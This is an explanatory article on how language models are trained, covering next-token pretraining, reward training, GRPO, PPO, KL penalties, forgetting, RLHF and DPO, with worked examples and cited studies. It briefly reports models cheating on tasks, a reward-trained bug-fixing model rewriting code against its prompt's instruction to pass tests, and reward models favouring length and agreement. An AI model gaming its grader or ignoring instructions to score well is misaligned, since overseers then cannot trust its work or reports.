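# Training language models to produce good answers instead of predicting the next token

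## Predicting text and being scored on answers

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in roughly two stages. They first train the model to predict the next piece of existing text. Then they score answers the model writes and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This second stage is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its actions rather than from examples to imitate. Both stages adjust the same network but toward different goals, which explains much of how current models behave, including their long written reasoning and some of the ways they cheat on tasks.

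### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

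Training on existing text needs no human labels, since the text already contains the right answer at every position. Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, uses the sentence "I do not like green eggs and ham": from "I" the model must predict "do", from "I do" it must predict "not", and so on to "ham". The loss at each position, the number that training tries to lower, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of three tokens the losses add up to

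L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)]

where p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) is the probability of the third token given the first two. Suppose the text is "Rain fell overnight", each word is one token, and the logarithms are natural ones:

| Actual token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| fell | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| overnight | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Whole text | 0.0004 | 7.82 |

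The total is also minus the logarithm of 0.0004, the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss is the same as raising that probability. If an adjustment to the network raised the probability of "overnight" from 0.1 to 0.3, the total would fall to 6.73. Dividing the original total by the number of tokens gives an average loss of 2.61. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that laboratories use this average, called "log-perplexity", to track how well their models predict.

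Likelihood training repeats this adjustment over web pages, books and code, often totalling 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. The simple goal of predicting text produces a complex model, because knowing some mathematics or chess helps it predict the last line of a proof or the next move in a chess commentary.

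### Where prediction and good answers part

A base model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation. Dalvi imagines asking GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, to write an article about American football. The most likely continuation may be the rest of the sentence, "and its influence on television in America", rather than an article. Lambert compares two real models on the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from the same base, names Bush in a full sentence and adds the dates of his two terms.

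A bigger problem than form is that a good predictor also reproduces the mistakes in its training text, at about the rate people make them. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" in 60% of cases in the training text and by "Sydney" in the other 40%. If the model gives "Canberra" probability p and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss at that position is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. A model with p = 0.99 would name the right city almost every time, but its loss would be 1.85, nearly three times as high. More likelihood training would therefore move p back towards 0.6, and the model would answer "Sydney" more often.

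An atlas and a careless forum post look different well before either names a city, and a strong predictor uses that difference. That is why people could get better answers out of base models by making a prompt look like the start of a careful text. The output is still a guess at how such a text would continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following "the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

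The obvious remedy is to change the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good example answers, often from hired writers, and train the model to maximize the likelihood of those answers. The formula is the same, except that the sum usually covers only the tokens of the answer. This can take far less data than pretraining. Dalvi notes that FLAN, an early model of this kind, was fine-tuned on about 250 million tokens after pretraining on 2.49 trillion, a ratio of about one to ten thousand.

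Fine-tuning of this sort teaches a model to answer, but the loss still does not measure how good an answer is. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms alike. Suppose the example answer is "The firm dismissed Ana". One model gives "dismissed" a probability of 0.1 because it has put 0.9 on "fired". Another gives "Ana" a probability of 0.1 because it has put 0.9 on "Ben", who kept his job. Each has a loss of 2.30 at that token, though only the model that names Ben would misinform a reader. The loss gives no credit for a correct answer in different words, and because probabilities add up to one, any probability the model puts on the alternative wording reduces what it can put on the example.

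Stiennon and colleagues list two further problems. Some of the human examples are poor, and the model learns to imitate those too. During training, the model makes every prediction from text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own output, so one odd word can lead to another.

### Scoring whole answers

Reward training starts from a prompt and needs no example answer. The model writes an answer, or several, and a grader gives each one a number, the reward. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely in that context and those of low-scoring answers less likely. The grader may be a program that checks a result, a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, a person, or another AI model. What training tries to raise is the average reward,

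J = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

where x is the prompt, y an answer and r(x, y) its reward. The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability.

In the Australian example, suppose the model answers "Canberra" six times out of ten and "Sydney" four times, and the grader gives 1 for the right city and 0 for the wrong one. The average reward is 0.6. In general it equals p, the probability of answering "Canberra", so it is highest at p = 1. A model at p = 0.6 can therefore still improve under this objective, even though it was already predicting text as well as it could. Wording no longer matters, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, though many people guess Sydney" all score 1. The model also trains on its own output, which removes most of the gap between training and use.

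Training on scored answers depends heavily on the grader. If the grader marked "Sydney" correct and "Canberra" wrong, the same procedure would drive p, the probability of "Canberra", to 0. And if the model never wrote "Canberra" during training, the grader would have no correct answer to reward.

After reward training, a model still takes in tokens and produces probabilities for the next one, but developers have tuned those probabilities for a different goal. Dalvi, who separates the machine from its training goal in this way, compares the model to a chess program that gives a probability to every possible next move and learns those probabilities from who won. In a base model, a probability of 0.6 on "Canberra" is an estimate of how often text continues that way. After reward training, it is better understood as a setting that helped whole answers score well. Popular accounts often make one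 of two mistakes, saying either that a model with reward training is no longer a next-token machine or that it must still only be predicting text because it produces one token at a time.

Reward training still relies partly on next-token prediction, though. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed next-token training into the reward stage, because reward training alone had made their model worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

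### From melodies to reasoning models

Training a model to imitate first and then to score well predates chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody. Tunes from such networks tend to wander and repeat a note too often. The team then trained a second copy with rewards for following rules of music theory, and used what is now called a KL penalty to discourage it from moving its probabilities away from the original's. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing. The method also raised the share of valid molecules when a network wrote chemical structures as strings of characters. The team didn't expect a few hand-written rules to capture everything that makes a melody good, so they used the penalty to preserve what the original had learned.

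In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-written rules with human judgements. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, and they tested theirs on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

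Lambert dates the first use of this method on language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, in what is still one of the cleaner comparisons between imitation and reward. After training on human comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries, the figure was 43%. The rewarded models wrote longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held equal, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter rewarded model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

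InstructGPT, described in a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the method to instructions in general. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, had 40 contractors rank outputs for 33,000 prompts, and ran reward training on 31,000 more. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. These figures measure the combined effect of the example answers and the rewards, so they don't show what the rewards achieved alone. They also reflect the tastes of a particular group, as the paper acknowledges, although contractors who had produced no training data gave similar verdicts. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released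 at the end of 2022, in a similar way.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a type that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Reward training had by then moved towards tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published such a recipe with its model R1. Lambert describes 2026 as the year of training on longer tasks, in which a model acts over many turns. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's index of model capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived, though the estimated turning point is in April, five months before o1-preview came out.

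Better evidence appeared in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how well their models predict text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, adds GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss (0.876 against about 0.902) but scored only 137. On these numbers, better prediction added about 10 points over GPT-4o, and OpenAI's work on o3 after pretraining added 22. That second figure also includes the benefit of letting o3 reason at length before it answers, so it probably overstates the effect of reward training alone.

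Text prediction is still a source of progress. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining, but pretraining has since begun to improve again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain.

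The two laboratories emphasize different stages of training. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that a base model's loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants in this later stage.

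## How a reward changes the model's probabilities

A reward is one number for a whole answer, but the answer may have thousands of tokens, and training has to adjust billions of parameters. Reward training mostly raises or lowers the probabilities of all the answer's tokens together. This method is crude, so it needs large numbers of answers to distinguish the tokens that affected the reward from those that didn't.

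### One training step

Each training step starts with the current model writing several answers to each prompt. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets a formal specification. At each step, the model wrote eight programs for each of 16 tasks, the verifier checked them, and the training software adjusted the model's parameters. The adjusted model then wrote a new set of programs for the next step.

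Working out the adjustment takes some mathematics. Nobody can calculate how a verifier's verdict would respond to a slight change in one parameter, because the verdict depends on the text and the text changes in jumps. The probability of each possible text changes smoothly, however. For a prompt x, the average reward is

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. The parameters affect only π. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, a list that gives the rate at which a quantity rises with each parameter. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇π equals π ∇ log π, so

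∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The last expression, called the policy gradient, is an average over answers that the model writes, so a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. To update the model, the software finds the parameter changes that would raise the log probability of each sampled answer, and makes those changes in proportion to the answer's reward.

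An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so every token gets the same multiplier. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the rest of the solution. But detours also appear in wrong solutions, so over many samples the effects partly cancel.

Raw rewards give a noisy training signal. If a grader's scores all lie between 7 and 9, every sampled answer gets a strong push upwards, and a poor answer becomes less likely only when better ones happen to be in the sample too. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) that subtracting any number b that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average. This is because the subtracted part averages to b times the gradient of Σ π(y | x), which is zero because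 the sum is always 1. When b is the model's average score on the prompt, the reward minus b is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the answer did than the model's average.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024, takes the baseline from the group of answers itself. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

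Suppose two answers out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two upward pushes and six downward ones add up to zero. Other results give other weights:

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
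|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The update therefore strongly pushes up the probability of a rare success and strongly pushes down that of a rare failure on an easy prompt. When all eight answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Tan describes a variant called DAPO that discards such groups. DAPO also changes how GRPO averages over the tokens of an answer, which affects how much long answers count.

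PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, learns its baseline. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. This allows different tokens in an answer to have different advantages. If the prediction jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 after a particular line of a proof, the tokens of that line get most of the credit. But the critic is another large network to train, which GRPO avoids. With PPO, developers who use a learned reward must keep four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model for the KL penalty.

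Both algorithms usually make several small updates from one batch of answers, because writing the answers takes a lot of computation. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so the software multiplies each token's advantage by ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping stops the updates from pushing a token's probability further once ρ has moved too far in the rewarded direction. With a limit of 20%, a token that the model wrote at probability 0.10 gets no further push up from that batch once it passes 0.12, and no further push down once it falls below 0.08. The limit applies to each batch separately, so hundreds of batches can still change a model greatly.

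### A weighted form of imitation

The quantity that the policy gradient raises, the log probability of a text, is the same one that pretraining raises. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make the connection exact. Take the model's own distribution over answers, multiply each probability by the reward, and rescale so that the total is one:

q(y) = π(y | x) r(x, y) / Z

where Z is the total before rescaling. For rewards that are never negative, a policy gradient step points in the same direction as a step of likelihood training on text drawn from q. With rewards of 0 and 1 this amounts to deleting the wrong answers and doing ordinary next-token training on the rest. In the Australian example, q consists entirely of "Canberra".

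Wang and colleagues put the whole family of methods into one formula, in which each token contributes ∇ log π times a weight. The methods differ in the weight and in the source of the text:

| Method | Text it trains on | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing text | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen example answers | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model's answers | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
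| Policy gradient without a baseline | The current model's answers | The reward |
| GRPO and PPO | The current model's answers, or very recent ones | The advantage, subject to clipping |

Reward training differs from imitation in three practical ways. The first is that the model learns from text it wrote itself, so training never pushes it towards an unfamiliar style or a line of reasoning it couldn't have produced. The drawback is that the model rarely has a chance to learn answers it hardly ever writes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. In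 a group of eight answers, the larger model would initially produce the quotation at least once about 25% of the time, and the smaller model about 4% of the time.

Reward training also lowers the probability of bad answers. The wrong answers it scores come from the model itself, so they show which mistakes this particular model tends to make, information that a collection of good examples doesn't contain. However, lowering the probability of one wrong answer doesn't determine where that probability goes, and some of it will go to other wrong answers.

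Training with a reward treats all answers with the same score alike. The model therefore isn't penalized for using a synonym of a word in an example answer, but it also doesn't learn any quality of the example that the grader doesn't measure. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs in short Python programs. Supervised fine-tuning on human fixes taught the model to make small edits like a person's, but these didn't reliably fix the bug. Training with a reward for passing the tests produced many more working programs, but the model made them work by rewriting the code from scratch, even though its prompt told it not to.

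### The KL penalty and the answers it favours

The KL penalty compares the model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of reward training. The measure of distance is the KL divergence between two distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The training goal becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of moving. This goal has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Written as a single sum over answers, the goal is

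Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression under π(y) does not add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The goal is then −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the goal is highest when the two are equal. The best policy's probability for each answer is therefore the original probability multiplied by an amount that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

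Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, the last two of them right:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

At β = 0.5, a right answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or 7.39, before rescaling. The four products are 0.50, 0.30, 1.11 and 0.37, which add up to 2.28. Dividing by that total gives the right answers a combined probability of 65%, up from 20%. C is still three times as likely as D because both were multiplied by the same factor, and A and B keep their ratio of five to three for the same reason.

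The optimal policy still gives wrong answers 35% of the time, because reducing that share further would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. A policy that gave only C and D, in their old ratio, would earn the full reward of 1 but have a KL divergence of 1.61, for a net value of 0.20. That matches the untrained model's net value to two decimal places, while the optimum reaches 0.41. The penalty also limits how much the probability of a rare answer can rise. At β = 0.5, with rewards between 0 and 1, an answer that started at one in a million can reach at most about seven in a million.

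Without the penalty, the goal is just the average reward, and every policy that gives only right answers earns the maximum. A model that always gives C earns the same reward as one that always gives D or one that gives a mix of the two, so the goal no longer determines which of these policies training will reach. Nothing in the goal discourages answers that score well only because the grader is mistaken, either. Still, developers often drop the penalty when they trust the grader. Tan dropped it, as did Shenfeld and colleagues.

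The starting model matters even then. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. In the example, that policy gives C 75% of the time and D 25%.

The proof requires a family of policies with a convenient geometry, which neural networks don't generally have. It also assumes that each round of training fits the rewarded answers almost completely before the model writes new ones. Real training takes small steps, which can behave differently. If the model had one adjustable number for each of the four answers, the first gradient step would raise C's number three times as much as D's, because the model writes C three times as often. The ratio would then start to grow beyond three to one. The theorem is better used to explain why training tends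 to stay near its starting point than to predict the exact probabilities.

### Two directions of divergence

KL(p ‖ q) is an average under p, so swapping the two distributions changes the result. Likelihood training minimizes it with the model as q, while reward training minimizes it with the model as p.

Likelihood training averages over the data. The loss equals KL(data ‖ π) plus the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. In the Australian example, the entropy is the loss of 0.67 that remained when the model matched the data exactly. The loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to text that occurs in the data. The model therefore has to spread its probability over everything people wrote, including their errors.

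In reward training with a penalty, the derivation above gives KL(π ‖ π*), an average over what the model writes. Leaving out some of the good answers costs little, while writing something that the target almost rules out costs a great deal. Suppose the target gives two good answers 50% each and a bad answer nothing:

| Model's probabilities (good, good, bad) | KL(target ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ target) |
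|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.22 | infinite |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

Likelihood training would favor the first model, which can give either good answer but gives a bad one 20% of the time, while reward training would favor the second, which always gives the same good answer. Researchers call the first tendency mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely answers.

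These tendencies apply only when the model isn't flexible enough to match the target exactly. Otherwise, it would match the target under either measure, and the optimum in the four-answer example keeps both right answers. Reward training may settle on a few answers because the penalty is weak or absent, or because a rare good answer doesn't turn up in the samples and so isn't reinforced. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, adds that rewarding a model for text it already favours tends to make it more confident, which would help explain why its answers become less varied.

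### What the model forgets

The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step that improves one answer also changes others. Tomihari finds that the internal features of two small models are fairly similar even across unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means they point the same way. Part of each update therefore makes the rewarded token more likely in every context. This overlap lets training on some problems help with others, but it can also damage abilities that the new training doesn't cover. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

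Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO preserved a model's older skills better than supervised fine-tuning did, although a mode-seeking method, which can drop some good answers, might be expected to drop old skills too. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies had supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, which stronger models had written for mathematics and chemistry. Others had GRPO on the same prompts, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. The team trained dozens of models at different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between the new task and six tests of older abilities, such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions. As the new skill improved, scores on the older tests hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning.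 They fell most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss on the older tests.

To find the cause, the researchers built a much smaller problem on which they could fully train hundreds of networks. A network had to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a 4. The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The KL divergence from the starting network to the trained one, measured on the new task alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the network. The size of the change in the parameters accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

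An intervention supports this explanation more strongly than the correlations do. The team calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's starting probabilities and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than the reward-trained ones. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a reward-trained network also matched reward training's trade-off. Reward training therefore protects old abilities by leading to a solution near the starting probabilities, and supervised fine-tuning can do the same with well-chosen example answers.

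On the chemistry task, reward training stayed close to the original model because it used the model's own text, not because it made bad answers less likely. The team tested these two explanations with two other methods. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, and it behaved much like GRPO. The other trained on both good and bad examples from outside the model, and it behaved much like supervised fine-tuning.

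Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts prevented most of it. In these experiments, KL divergence predicted forgetting less reliably than Shenfeld and colleagues had found.

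Chen and colleagues also use bell curves in place of language to explain why mode-seeking can protect old skills. If the model is a single curve over the old skill, it must move or stretch to reach a new skill, and reward training loses slightly more of the old skill than likelihood training does. If the model already has two curves, one over the old skill and one near the new, reward training shifts the second and leaves the first almost untouched, while likelihood training on examples of the new skill moves probability from the first curve to the second. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that in a similar two-curve model, likelihood training on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero. Training towards a target that includes the old behaviour preserves that behaviour, but this can fail once it becomes so rare that a batch of the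 model's own samples contains none of it.

A direct challenge came in November 2026. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting came from the settings of supervised fine-tuning. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, then lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the batch size (the number of examples behind each adjustment). The table gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks, in percentage points:

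| Model and new task | Fine-tuning, original settings | Fine-tuning, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

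The gap in forgetting disappears in the larger model and shrinks from more than 20 points to between 2 and 4 in the smaller one. The large losses reported for supervised fine-tuning therefore come more from aggressive training than from imitation. Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the damage appears when a model must write out an answer, and much less when it only picks from fixed options. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it seems to have lost, but no longer reliably answer in the right form.

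This criticism applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the best trade-offs from many settings, including the gentle learning rate and batch size that worked for the larger Llama model on general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning also didn't catch up everywhere in the new experiments. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared it with self-distillation, in which a model learns on its own text from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. The two were about equal on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, with settings chosen to balance learning against forgetting, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

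Other recent results suggest that the fit between the examples and the model also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), example answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, and the fine-tuned Qwen model beat the reward-trained ones on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This agrees with the idea that moving away from the starting model causes forgetting, since a related model's answers are closer to what the model would have written itself. Staying close to the starting model can also slow learning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reward training preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's original internal circuits than fine-tuning on examples did, but took longer to learn the task.

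Reward training can still harm a model's existing abilities. InstructGPT's scores fell on several public tests during its reward stage, although *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models had a negligible loss of instruction-following after further reward training. Wang and colleagues describe a study at Anthropic in which training on human preferences lowered the test scores of small models and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The best-supported view is that a model usually forgets little when it trains on text it has just generated, over a wide range of settings, and that supervised fine-tuning can often achieve the same result with gentle settings and well-matched examples.

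## Rewards learned from human preferences

Developers rely on human judgement when no program can check an answer, such as whether advice is sensible or a summary is clear. They show someone two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written examples. Developers then train a reward model to predict people's choices, and use its score as the reward when training the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It made models far more useful, but it can also reinforce qualities that raters like even when they don't make an answer better, such as length and agreement.

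### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to people's choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

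P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability:

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The reward model is trained by maximum likelihood, as a language model is, but it learns to predict which of two answers a person preferred instead of the next token. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

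For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have predicted all their choices. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%.

The formula uses only differences, so adding ten points to every answer's score for a prompt wouldn't change the result. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with other answers to the same prompt. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another, which isn't the same as how much better that answer is. Suppose 95% of raters prefer neat formatting to plain text, but only 73% notice a factual error and choose the correct answer. Formatting is then worth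 2.9 points and accuracy 1.0. If the two effects add together, the reward model will score a neatly formatted wrong answer 1.9 points above a plain correct one.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which the previous section derived:

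π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(A over B) = σ(β log [π*(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π*(B) / π_ref(B)])

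This expresses people's choices entirely in terms of the policy. Developers can put the model they are training in the place of π* and adjust it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ is then 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, so the predicted probability that people would choose the preferred answer is now two in three.

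Each DPO step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the rejected answer being the preferred one, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.05 once the model predicts the correct choice with 95% confidence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarization and dialogue.

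DPO is simpler and takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write answers during training. This is also its main weakness, because the model learns from a fixed collection of answers and gets no feedback on the new mistakes it starts to make. The loss also depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

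### What the feedback improved

InstructGPT's wins over GPT-3 came partly from supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Comparing it with a model that had only that fine-tuning better measures the effect of the reward stage. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to such a model of the same size about 73% of the time.

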